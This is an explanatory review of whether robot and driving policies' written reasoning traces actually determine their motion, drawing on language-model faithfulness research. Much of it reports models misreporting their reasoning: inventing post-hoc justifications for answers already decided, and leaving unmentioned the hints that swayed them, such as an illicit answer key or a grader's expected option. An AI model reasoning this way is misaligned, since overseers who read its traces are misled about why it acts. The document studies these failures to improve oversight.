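# Chain-of-thought faithfulness in robot policies: which findings from language models carry over

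## Robot policies that reason in words, and what faithful reasoning means

A vision-language-action policy, or robot policy for short, is a neural network that takes camera images and a plain-language instruction and outputs motion for a robot or vehicle. Before they move, some of these policies write a short text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, that describes the scene and sets out what to do next. The technique comes from language models, which solve hard problems more often when they write out intermediate steps before the answer.

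Researchers have found that a language model's written explanation can be convincing and still have little to do with what produced its answer, and they have built tests to detect this. The problem matters in practice for robots because, as *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) points out, developers of reasoning policies offer the reasoning trace as a means of oversight, so that a person can read the robot's plan and rewrite it when it is wrong. If the robot's motion does not depend on the text, reading the plan gives false reassurance and rewriting it does not change what the robot does.

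### From images to motion, with text in between

Most robot policies are built from a vision-language model, a network trained on internet data to answer questions about pictures. The model processes text and images as small units called tokens. To turn it into a policy, engineers convert recordings of people operating robots into training data, with the movements also represented as tokens, and train the model further on them. OpenVLA, a widely used open-source policy from 2024, sorts each dimension of an arm's movement into one of 256 bins. It outputs seven tokens per time step, with no text in between.

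Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced reasoning in words to robot policies in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They suspected that mapping images directly to movements would work poorly for unfamiliar objects and instructions that would make a person stop and think. They also doubted that the usual chain of thought, which breaks a task into subtasks, would be enough for a robot, since a plan that ignores where things are cannot guide an arm. So they trained OpenVLA to write a trace that starts with the overall task and ends with physical details. The model restates the task, lists a plan, picks the current subtask, names a movement such as "move left", and then gives the pixel position of the gripper and the outline of every object in view. It outputs the action tokens immediately after the trace.

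On tasks with new objects, scenes and instructions, the policy's success rate was 28 percentage points higher than OpenVLA's, without any additional robot data. But the policy ran more slowly, because it had to generate about 350 tokens per time step instead of 7. Zawalski and colleagues recovered some of the speed by keeping the upper parts of the trace, such as the plan, fixed for several steps. Part of the displayed text is then generated from an earlier image than the one the arm is responding to.

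Nobody had recorded what the human operators were thinking, so Zawalski and colleagues added reasoning traces to existing recordings. An object detector supplied the outlines, a script computed the movement phrase from where the arm went over the next four time steps, and Google's Gemini model wrote the plan and a brief explanation of each movement. The phrase "move left" in the training data therefore describes a movement that had already taken place. A policy can learn from such data that certain words and motions occur together without learning to work out the motion from the words.

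### Three routes from the trace to the motion

How much a trace can influence the robot's motion depends on how the text connects to the action decoder, the part of the policy that turns internal states into motion commands. Developers use several designs, and three of them recur in experiments on faithfulness.

The most direct approach is to put text and motion in one sequence. In *DeepThinkVLA*, Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a policy for robot arms that first generates its reasoning trace word by word. The program then appends 70 empty slots, one for each of seven movement dimensions at each of ten time steps, and the network fills them all in a single pass. The filled slots form an action chunk, a short sequence of motion commands. When the arm has executed the chunk, the policy takes a new image and writes a new trace. Trinh and colleagues recorded a trace for the instruction to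 turn on a stove. It gives the locations of the stove and its knob, includes a statement that the arm is in position, and ends with "Turn the knob on the stove."

While the network fills the slots, each slot can attend to the trace, drawing information from the internal states at those positions, and also to the instruction and the image tokens. The image can therefore bypass the trace and shape the motion directly, whatever the trace contains. Training does little to prevent this. In the first stage, the policy learns to imitate 273,465 annotated frames, with traces written by other vision-language models. In the second, it trains in simulation and receives a reward for completing the task and a small one for keeping the trace in the right format, but the trace's content is not directly rewarded.

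A second design uses a separate network to generate the motion. In NVIDIA's driving policy, described in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a vision-language model processes images from several cameras and the car's recent movement, and writes a brief explanation of what the car should do. A smaller network, the action expert, then produces the path using flow matching, a method closely related to the diffusion models that generate pictures. It starts with random noise and refines it in ten steps into a sequence of accelerations and curvatures. The resulting path has 64 waypoints, ten per second, covering 6.4 seconds of driving.

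At every refinement step, the action expert attends to the key-value cache, which stores the internal states that the vision-language model computed for each token. The cache covers the images, the car's recent movement and the trace, so here too the images can influence the motion without going through the trace. The model also had access to the images when it computed the states for the trace's words, so those states can hold visual information that the words don't convey.

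NVIDIA took more care than most over the content of the traces. The annotators, some of them human and many of them models such as GPT-5, may cite only causes visible in the two seconds before a decision. They also see the following six seconds to identify what the driver did, so they explain a decision whose outcome they already know. In a final training stage, NVIDIA rewards the policy for good reasoning, for agreement between reasoning and action, and for the quality of the path. A later version, Alpamayo v1.5, keeps the architecture and adds more of this reward-based training.

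The third design connects the language model to a separate planner through a single token. In the driving policy ORION (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the language model first answers a series of questions about what the scene looks like, which objects matter and what the car should do. It then produces a special planning token, and the planner generates the path from that token alone. Image information can reach the planning token without passing through the written answers. According to the formula in *ORION*, the token depends on the tokens for the current scene and the scene's history, as well as the question and the generated answers. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same architecture as having 513 vision tokens in that final step, alongside the three written answers.

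All three designs therefore allow the trace to steer the motion, but none forces it to. Readers can wrongly assume that it does when a diagram shows an arrow from text to action. *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 105 papers on language in robots and other embodied agents, lists this mistake among its recurring errors of inference. According to the survey, a readable intermediate step does not show that the agent relies on it when acting, and placing language close to the motor output does not show what the language contributed.

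### Faithful, plausible and functional

The standard terms come from research on language processing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and it can be either one without the other. The paper's example of a plausible but unfaithful explanation comes from a text generator that is trained on explanations written by people and then comments on another model's decisions. The generator will learn to sound like a person explaining, regardless of what the other model did. The training data for robot reasoning traces are similar.

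Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines apply directly to robots. The first is that human judgment of an explanation's quality cannot measure faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether the explanation matched the model's inner process would not need the explanation. A panel that rates a driving policy's traces as sensible has measured their plausibility. The second is that a claim that a model is transparent by design needs to be verified like any other. This includes the claim that a policy is transparent because it writes its reasoning before it moves. They also advise against a yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find a counterexample. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and on which inputs.

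Robotics researchers usually justify a reasoning trace by the improvement in performance, so they also need to distinguish functional reasoning from faithful reasoning. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning functional if it improves the policy's decisions and faithful if it reflects the process that selects the action. The 28-point gain from embodied chain of thought is evidence of functional reasoning, but it doesn't show that the arm followed the text. Learning to name objects and predict their positions might also improve the network's handling of images, which could improve the arm's movements without the text guiding them. Reasoning can also be faithful without being functional. If a car brakes because its trace includes a pedestrian who isn't there, the trace reflects how the action was selected but makes the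 decision worse.

### What it would take for the trace to mediate the motion

Write *o* for the observation (the images, the instruction and the state of the robot), *z* for the trace and *a* for the action. A reasoning policy produces the trace first and the action second, so the probability of a given pair is

p(z, a | o) = p(z | o) × p(a | z, o).

Both Yin and colleagues and Foutter and colleagues describe their policies this way. The equation is the product rule of probability, so it holds for any policy, including one that ignores its own reasoning trace. The second factor, p(a | z, o), shows how much the trace affects the motion. At one extreme, it equals p(a | o), and the trace makes no difference to the motion. At the other, it equals p(a | z), and the trace fully mediates the motion, meaning that the observation influences the action only through the trace.

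Observing the policy is not always enough to tell the two extremes apart. In many experiments the network picks its most probable word at every position, so the same observation always produces the same trace. The trace's effect on the action then cannot be separated from the observation's unless an experimenter overwrites the trace. In the notation of causal inference, the quantity of interest is p(a | do(z = z′), o), the distribution of actions a when the experimenter sets the trace z to z′ and leaves the observation o unchanged.

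Foutter and colleagues build their strictest definition on this idea. Their driving policy writes a trace in three stages: a description of the scene, a justification for the next move, and a short command such as "lane keeping" or "turn right". The policy is mechanistically faithful if a change to any stage carries through the later stages into the motion, and the observation cannot restore the original action through another channel. For example, if someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car must turn right. Foutter and colleagues consider this condition generally impractical to train for directly, so they substitute a weaker, behavioral one, that the parts of the trace should be consistent with each other, with the scene and with the motion. Every mechanistically faithful policy would pass a perfect consistency check, but so could a policy that computes its motion entirely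 from the observation, bypassing the trace. Consistency is therefore necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

Full mediation, in which the input affects the action only through the written trace, is too strict a standard for a robot. The words "turn right" don't specify where the curb is or how tightly to turn, so a network that received only those words could not steer. Traces with pixel coordinates, like those of Zawalski and colleagues, include more of what the arm needs, but still no depth. Partial mediation is a more realistic standard. The text might determine which object the gripper goes for, or whether the car brakes, while the image determines the exact path. This fits the graded notion of faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg recommend, and it means that a report on a robot policy should state which features of the motion follow the trace.

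A robot's motion can also depend on the text of a trace without depending on its meaning. The trace's length, or a word that is frequent in the training data, can shift the network's internal states and so change the motion. A trace counts as faithful only if editing its words changes the motion in the direction the new words imply.

### Agreement between words and motion

Some robotics papers use "faithfulness" in a weaker sense. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines an "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" as the mismatch between the plan a policy writes and the physical outcome of its actions. In the paper's example, the plan is to pick up a can of soup, but the arm picks up the cream cheese. This mismatch mattered because, on familiar tasks, the policy's written plans were correct and most failures came from the motion.

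Their remedy shows how much this notion differs from the causal one. The policy generates several candidate motions for the same plan, a simulator predicts where each would lead, and a separate vision-language model picks the candidate whose outcome best matches the text. Agreement improves, and the executed motion now depends on the plan, but only through this selection step outside the policy. The policy still generates each candidate the same way as before.

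Wu and colleagues measure how well a model's words match its motion, for which "word-motion agreement" is a neutral term. Agreement can be high even when the trace has no effect on the motion. For example, a red light in the image may independently lead the language part of a network to write "stop" and the action decoder to brake. Text and motion would then match at every traffic light, but deleting the text would not change the motion. Disagreement is more informative, because a car that accelerates after writing "stop" in its trace cannot have been following the trace at that moment.

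### The tests

Researchers have developed several faithfulness tests for language models, most of which involve changing something and observing the output. Tests for post-hoc rationalization examine whether a model had already settled on its output before it wrote its reasons. In a biasing-feature test, researchers add something to the input that shifts the output, then check whether the reasoning trace mentions it. In a truncation test, they shorten or delete the trace and check whether the output changes. In a substitution test, they replace all or part of the trace, for instance by inserting an error, while keeping all other inputs fixed. In a paraphrase test, they reword the trace without changing its meaning, which should leave the output unchanged.

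Any edit to a trace could disturb the network through the editing process itself. To check for this, Nguyen and colleagues use a self-splice control, in which they run the model's own trace through the editing pipeline and confirm that the motion does not change.

### Where researchers run the tests, and how they score motion

Researchers can judge a text answer by reading it, but to judge a robot's motion they need to run it in a real or simulated environment or compare it with a recording. Most of the evidence on faithfulness in robot policies comes from three benchmarks.

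*LIBERO* (2023) is a set of simulated manipulation tasks for a robot arm, usually scored by the percentage of attempts in which the arm completes the task. Its four most common suites have ten tasks each. Trinh and colleagues examined the task specifications and found that the suites differ greatly in how much the robot needs language, a difference that results tables don't show.

| LIBERO suite | Scenes | Goals | What language must supply |
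|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | ten different goals | the goal itself |
| Spatial | 1 | always a bowl on a plate | which of two identical bowls |
| Object | 10 | always an object into a basket | which object |
| Long | 9 | ten different goals, mostly in several parts | little, because the scene fixes the task |

The last column affects how to interpret any test. In the Long suite, a policy can infer the task from the image, so finding that a corrupted trace has no effect shows little about whether the policy would follow its text when it had to. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks share one scene, so the robot cannot tell from the image which task to perform.

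CARLA is an open driving simulator of towns and traffic. Fu and colleagues evaluated ORION on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes that cover 44 kinds of traffic situation. Its driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions. Nguyen and colleagues used CARLA to stage scenes with exactly one important feature, such as a pedestrian or a stop sign. ORION was trained on CARLA images, but the Alpamayo models were trained on data from real roads. The simulator's images are unlike that data, which probably makes the Alpamayo models rely more on their text in CARLA than they would on a real street.

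Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues (2021) built the third benchmark, *nuPlan*, from 1,500 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. They also supplied a simulator in which other software can drive through the recorded situations. They wanted to move away from the then common practice of comparing a short predicted path with the recorded one.

That older practice is open-loop scoring. The policy predicts a motion, the evaluator measures how far the prediction is from the recorded motion, and the next image comes from the recording regardless of the prediction. In closed-loop scoring, the simulator executes the predicted motion, so an early mistake changes what the policy sees afterwards. LIBERO and CARLA normally work this way. The nuPlan challenge, described in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), had one open-loop track and two closed-loop tracks, one with traffic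 that reacted to the car and one with traffic that didn't. Imitation-learned planners scored relatively well in the open-loop track, but a mostly rule-based planner won in closed loop. Closed-loop results also depend on how the simulated traffic behaves. The reactive cars in the original benchmark follow a simple rule, and when *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced them with cars whose behavior was learned from data, the rule-based planners lost much of their advantage.

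The most common open-loop measure is the average displacement error, or ADE. If the policy predicts positions x₁ to x_T and the reference positions at the same moments are r₁ to r_T, then

ADE = (1/T) × (‖x₁ − r₁‖ + ‖x₂ − r₂‖ + … + ‖x_T − r_T‖),

where ‖x − r‖ is the straight-line distance between two points. Suppose a policy with Alpamayo's 64 waypoints gets the steering exactly right on a straight road but drives one meter per second too fast. The error is 0.1 meters at the first waypoint and 6.4 meters at the last, and the ADE is 3.25 meters. A car that followed the recording closely and then swerved at the very end could get the same figure.

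ADE measured against a human recording shows how closely the policy drives like that person did on that occasion. If adding a trace lowers ADE, that is evidence that the reasoning is functional, but it cannot show that the reasoning is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out judging faithfulness by comparison with human answers, because an explanation of a bad decision can still be faithful. But ADE can be computed against any reference path. An experimenter can use the path the policy predicts with its own trace as the reference, then compute the distance to the path it predicts from the same images with an altered trace.

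## Post-hoc rationalization: deciding first and explaining afterwards

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that a language model's trace does not necessarily cause the answer that follows it. The model may have reached the answer while processing the question, then written the trace to justify it, which would make the trace a post-hoc rationalization. A post-hoc trace can still be faithful. Someone who makes a snap decision can sometimes say correctly afterwards why they made it, and a model might do the same.

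### Opposite questions, same answer

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for rationalization without planting a bias in the prompt or editing any trace. They wrote pairs of yes-or-no questions that differ only in the order of the things compared. One pair asks whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. One answer must be yes and the other no. A model that keeps giving the same answer to both cannot be reasoning consistently across the pair, even if each trace looks sensible.

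Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on this pair. On the river question, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and it answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. By the same reasoning, the answer for the salt flat is yes, but the model answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of those traces, instead of comparing hemispheres, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

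The full test had 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten answers per question from each of 15 models released in 2024 and 2025. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, the model had to lean toward yes or no by at least 5% across all questions of that type, and that lean had to favor the wrong answer on the question it got wrong more often. These conditions filter out most random mistakes. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude Haiku 3.5 and 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had two unfaithful pairs (0.04%) when it could reason for up to 1,024 tokens. With a limit of 64,000 tokens its rate rose slightly, because it made up reasons for answers to some questions it had previously declined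 to answer.

Some of these cases may instead result from faulty recall. Rewording a question may change which facts the model recalls, and the trace may then faithfully show how the model reasoned from the wrong facts to the wrong answer. Arcuschin and colleagues consider rationalization more likely, partly because they could detect the bias in the model's internal states before it began to reason, but they call their evidence preliminary.

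The same design could work for a driving policy. If an experimenter mirrors a street scene, left and right should swap in both the trace and the motion, at least where traffic rules are the same for left and right.

### Reading the decision before the trace

A more direct test is to look for the answer inside the network before the model has written anything. Researchers do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the model's eventual answer from its internal states. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) probed five small language models on four yes-or-no tasks. They averaged the internal state at the last token of the prompt over the questions that the model went on to answer yes, did the same for the questions it answered no, and used the difference between the two averages as the probe's direction.

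The probe's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On three tasks the AUC was above 0.9 for nearly every model. On the fourth, logical deduction, it was between 0.69 and 0.88. Writing a trace also improved accuracy the most on this task, which suggests that the models worked out more of the answer as they wrote.

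Cox and colleagues then added a multiple of the probe's direction to the internal states while the model was writing. This often flipped the answer, and the trace changed to match the new answer. One model, steered toward calling a sentence about Lionel Messi plausible, wrote that Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the trace stated true premises and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. The evidence has a gap because the steering continued while the model wrote its final answer and could have affected that answer directly.

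Models also seem to choose actions before they explain them. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) probed the internal states of two reasoning models that had to decide whether to call a software tool. Before the models had written any reasoning, the probe predicted their decisions with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. Pushing the internal states toward the opposite decision flipped between 7% and 79% of choices, depending on the model and benchmark. In one example, the user asks for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool available is a volume control. The unaltered model explains that it cannot play music, while the altered model produces reasoning that leads it to set the volume to 100.

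Models tend to settle on an answer earlier when the question is easier. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. On questions that mostly require recall, a probe could read the final answer long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy started much lower and improved gradually as the reasoning progressed. If robot policies behave the same way, rationalization should be most common in routine situations, such as following a lane, and less common in the rare situations where an overseer most wants to read the trace.

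Probe results need careful interpretation, particularly those from the middle of a trace. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested a small model on puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model first named a wrong candidate, their probe identified that candidate 97% of the time but the eventual answer only 22% of the time, barely above chance. A probe can therefore detect the word the model is about to write, which can be mistaken for a settled decision. The pattern reversed with a different model, task and type of probe. The problem is smaller for probes applied before the trace, because the answer is not the next word there.

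Training also affects whether a policy decides before it reasons. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares a policy trained to reason about whether to intervene with a classifier that decides directly. Before any reasoning was written, a probe could predict the classifier's decision almost perfectly (AUC 0.997). The probe's AUC for the reasoning policy was only 0.664, close to the 0.631 achievable from the input text alone, and that policy's decision became readable only near the end of the trace. So a policy that writes out its reasoning before acting can form its decision while writing.

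### Training traces written in hindsight

Training data is another possible source of rationalization in robot policies, because whoever writes the reasoning traces often knows the outcome. Zawalski and colleagues computed their movement phrases from motion that had already happened, and NVIDIA's annotators see what the driver did next.

Annotating models are explicitly told to justify actions that have already been chosen. In *Think Twice, Act Once*, Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated household agent that chooses actions in words, such as picking up an apple, and leaves the movements to the simulator. They asked OpenAI's o3 model to explain why the agent should take each recorded action, given the instruction and everything that had happened so far. The actions were fixed, so o3 had to justify each one as recorded. For one of the two benchmarks, the recordings came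 from an earlier policy that had learned by trial and error, and they contained only instructions, images and actions. o3 could therefore offer a good reason for each action, but it had no access to the reason that policy had acted on.

*Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (Ganai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts the same way. Its algorithm gives a large pretrained model the situation and the recorded action, and prompts it for several kinds of text, including a plan, the current subtask, the next move and an explanation of that move. The algorithm then selects traces by how well they predict the action.

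To do this, they train one network in two roles. In the first, it sees only the observation *o* and produces a trace *z* and then an action *a*, as a robot must. In the second, it sees the observation and the recorded action and produces a trace that explains the action in hindsight. Write *p* for the probabilities in the first role and *q* for those in the second. For each recording, the network samples several traces in hindsight, and each one gets the weight

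w(z) = p(z, a | o) / q(z | o, a) = p(a | z, o) × p(z | o) / q(z | o, a).

The first factor on the right is large if the trace makes the recorded action more probable. The remaining ratio is small if the trace is much more probable when the action is already known than when it isn't. Ganai and colleagues sample one trace with probability proportional to its weight, and train the final policy on the selected traces.

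On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, the policy trained on selected traces succeeded in 79.5% of attempts, compared with 78.6% for one trained on all the text and 75.9% for one without reasoning. Its traces were half as long as the full ones. The selection favored short statements of the move, the subtask and the gripper's position. It tended to drop explanations of why a move or subtask was right, because they added little to the prediction of the action. A human overseer would read those explanations as the robot's reasons. Short movement phrases predict the action better, partly because they come close to describing it.

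A policy can benefit from training on reasoning traces without writing them at run time. Ganai and colleagues tested their policies on a real robot arm, having them output actions without first writing a trace. Across nine tasks, the policy trained on selected traces succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with 53% for the policy trained without any reasoning.

### Do hindsight labels produce hindsight reasoning?

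A policy trained on rationalizations does not necessarily rationalize. At run time it has no recorded action to explain, so it must write the trace from the observation alone and then generate a motion conditioned on the trace. Hindsight labels could even make the motion depend more on the text. Suppose a recorded driver passed an obstacle on the left when both sides were clear, and the annotator wrote that the left side offered more room. The word "left" then provides information about the motion that the image does not, so the action decoder learns to rely on it. When the policy later faces a similar obstacle, writing "left" may determine which side it takes, even though the stated reason is made up.

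However, training on hindsight labels arguably rewards a policy for estimating the action early and then choosing observations to match. An annotator who knows that the driver braked will mention the pedestrian at the curb, but might not if the driver had continued. To imitate such text well, a policy has to predict whether the car will brake before it describes the scene. NVIDIA restricts annotators to causes visible before the decision, which keeps out facts from the future but doesn't stop annotators from selecting facts to fit the outcome.

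In the same policy, the conclusion can steer the motion while the reasons are chosen to fit the conclusion. The origin of the labels is therefore a reason to suspect rationalization, but it isn't enough to determine whether a particular policy rationalizes. Applying a probe like the one Cox and colleagues used to a robot policy's internal states just before the trace would show whether the coming maneuver can already be predicted from them. Pushing those states toward another maneuver would then show whether the early estimate has any effect.

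### Putting the explanation after the decision

In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto instead changed the order of the output. Their policy combines an image encoder with a seven-billion-parameter language model, and they trained it on two tasks. In the navigation task, set in underground car parks, the policy follows signs to an exit or elevator and outputs a command such as "turn right". In the path task, on open roads, it outputs five waypoints toward a target such as a parked car.

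In the usual order, which they call think-then-act, the policy writes the trace and then the decision. For decide-then-explain, they moved the same text behind the decision in the training data, so that the policy computes

p(z, a | o) = p(a | o) × p(z | a, o).

This second policy is built to explain its decisions only after making them. If a policy needed the trace to decide well, moving the trace after the decision should worsen its performance.

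They had reason to expect otherwise, because traces had helped only their weakest model. They scored navigation by F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 100% for perfect answers. Adding a trace raised F1 from 63.73% to 68.89% for a model that had only learned to connect images to text, but lowered it from 73.49% to 72.14% for a model also trained on driving data and traffic signs.

To measure what the decision depends on, Lin and colleagues defined two quantities. Write *v* for the images, *i* for the instruction and *a* for the correct decision. The visual contribution is

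c_v = log p(a | v, i) − log p(a | ṽ, i),

where ṽ is a black frame in place of the images. The reasoning contribution is

c_r = log p(a | v, i, z) − log p(a | v, i, z̃),

where z̃ is a string of meaningless padding tokens as long as the trace. Each measures how much less probable the correct decision becomes when its source is blanked out. Lin and colleagues averaged both over the test set. They also trained a mixed model on equal shares of the two orders, which can produce either one on request.

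| Training | Output order | Navigation F1 | c_v | c_r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-then-act | Trace first | 72.14% | 0.25 | 1.81 |
| Decide-then-explain | Decision first | 74.50% | 1.27 | 0 |
| Mixed | Trace first | 71.71% | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Mixed | Decision first | 74.04% | 1.85 | 0 |

The policy that decided first did best, beating the model without any traces by one point. As with Ganai and colleagues' arm, the text seems to have helped during training. The zeros in the last column follow from the setup, since a decision cannot depend on text that doesn't exist yet. If the logarithm is natural, a c_r of 1.81 means that blanking the trace made the correct command about six times less probable on average. That drop is substantial, but some of it may come from the padding itself, since the policy was trained on meaningful traces.

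The two models that wrote the trace first had nearly the same F1, but their reasoning contributions were 1.81 and 0.31. Two policies can therefore perform about equally well and produce the same kind of text but differ greatly in how much they depend on it, and performance figures do not show this difference.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that comparing separately trained policies does not isolate the effect of the order at run time. Their abstract also mentions a test that makes the policy trained to think first decide first instead, but they report no figures for it. The mixed model provides partial evidence, because the same network scored 2.3 points higher when it gave its decision first.

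In the path task, the order of the trace and the decision hardly mattered. ADE was 1.83 meters with the trace first and 1.80 meters with the decision first, and the reasoning contribution was only 0.09 even when the trace came first. The trace influenced the choice of a command far more than it influenced the shape of a path.

To check the result on a robot arm, Lin and colleagues trained OpenVLA on LIBERO-90 with the reasoning placed either before or after the action. It succeeded in 67.1% of attempts when it reasoned first and 69.2% when it acted first, compared with a published figure of 62.0% without reasoning. With ten attempts at each of 90 tasks, chance alone could produce a two-point gap. The experiment suggests that acting first does not lower the success rate, but it is weak evidence that acting first raises it.

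Some developers have begun to build policies whose motions do not depend on the reasoning text written during the same step. In *TacitVLA* (2026), the network that generates the motion does not attend to that text, so the robot does not have to wait for it. Because this design prevents the text from causing that step's motion, researchers do not need to test whether it did.

### Copying the conclusion

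Lin and colleagues also ran a substitution test on the policy that thinks first. They replaced every navigation trace with the same text and left the images and instruction unchanged. Navigation F1 fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. They conclude that the reasoning causally controls the decision.

The inserted text describes a right-turn exit sign and a road curving to the right, and it ends with "Navigation decision: turn right." The policy then has to output a navigation decision, which it could do by copying the last few words without using the description of the sign or road. The sharp drop in F1 shows that the text before the decision strongly affects it, but doesn't show which part of the text is responsible.

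To rule out copying, Lin and colleagues ran a second version in which the policy wrote its own trace for each scene. They then swapped only the directional words in its decision, so that "turn left" became "turn right", and F1 fell to 16.80%. They take this as proof that the policy follows the conclusion of the reasoning and is not matching words. But a copying policy would copy the swapped words, so both explanations predict the drop. In their printed example, the altered trace still cites a left-turn elevator sign as the basis for turning right. If the policy had been weighing the steps, this contradiction should have protected some of its correct answers. The small difference between 11.84% and 16.80% suggests that it protected few, if any.

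A better test would alter the reasons and leave out the conclusion. Li Auto already has suitable traces. Lin and colleagues wrote a second, more concise set, and their printed example ends with the right-turn sign and the permitted directions, without stating a decision. The policy trained on these traces reached an F1 of 73.85%. If swapping the sign in such a trace changed the command, the policy must be using the premise. The published replacement results cover only the original traces.

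Even a clean result would not show where the decision normally comes from. When Cox and colleagues tested models on spotting anachronisms, the models rarely changed their answer when an ellipsis replaced the trace, so they did not need the trace. But when the trace contained a mistake pointing to the opposite answer, every model switched more than half the time. A model can settle on an answer early and still change it when the trace contradicts it. The Li Auto policy may be similar, although its high reasoning contribution suggests that it depends on its trace more than those models did.

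The paths changed much less than the commands did. When Lin and colleagues inserted a fixed trace with an instruction to steer right toward a silver SUV, ADE rose only from 1.83 to 2.00 meters. ADE measures distance from the recorded drive, so it may understate how far the path moved from the one the policy would otherwise have chosen. Still, the small increase is consistent with the small contribution of reasoning in the path task. An overseer who rewrites the final line of a trace might therefore redirect the car at a junction, but the exact path would still depend mostly on the image.

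### Better driving without better reasoning

If a policy acts on its reasoning, we might expect training that improves its driving to improve its reasoning too. Foutter and colleagues tested this on NVIDIA's Alpamayo by comparing a version trained only to imitate annotated recordings with one also trained with reinforcement learning. For 200 driving samples, an annotator looked at the image and both versions' reasoning traces, then judged whether the traces differed in substance and whether each matched the scene. Foutter and colleagues then computed which version's path was closer to the recorded one, measuring errors across the road and along it separately.

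Reinforcement learning reduced sideways error most reliably when it also produced the better trace. But the paths often improved in other cases, including some where neither trace matched the scene and some where the annotator preferred the older version's reasoning. When the two traces were alike, errors along the road fell by similar amounts whether or not the reasoning matched the scene. Foutter and colleagues describe the link between reasoning quality and driving as weak and inconclusive.

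That description is fair, but the experiment was small. Dividing the 200 samples by verdict leaves few in some groups, and all the verdicts came from one annotator. The verdicts also measure whether a trace is plausible for the scene, not whether the car acted on it. Reinforcement learning may have taught the action expert to produce better paths from the same text, in which case the trace could matter as much as before. Swapping the two versions' traces while keeping the images fixed would help test this. If the newer version kept its advantage with the older version's text, the improvement would lie in how it turns images and text into motion.

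## Biasing features: inputs that steer the motion but go unmentioned

A probe can show that a model favors an answer before it writes its reasons, but not why. In a biasing-feature test, the researcher supplies the cause by adding an input feature that should not affect the answer, then checks whether the trace mentions it. The test doesn't require access to the model's internal states or edits to the trace.

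### Hints in text

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they gave models worked examples in which the correct option always came first, and in another, they suggested an answer in the prompt. The models' answers shifted toward the favored option, but their traces gave other reasons for it and left out the pattern or the suggestion.

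*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) applied the idea to reasoning models, which learn to write long traces before answering. The study put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

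Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model first answered 498 questions without a hint, then answered them again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to that option, which happened 10,276 times. The faithfulness rate is the share of those cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint:

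faithfulness rate = (influenced and acknowledged) / (influenced).

The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It depended little on model size but heavily on the method used to judge the traces. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge, and a second method that searched for telltale words, then passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

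| Hint | What the prompt contains | Acknowledged, Claude judge | Acknowledged, word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | a claim that the model chose this option before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | a professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | an answer key in the question's data tags | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | the option an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | an answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

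The two methods differ most on the professor's opinion, which is the most acknowledged hint under one and the second least acknowledged under the other. The word search counts any mention of the professor, whereas Claude had to decide whether the trace relied on the opinion to reach its answer. A model can mention a hint and still present its answer as the result of independent reasoning.

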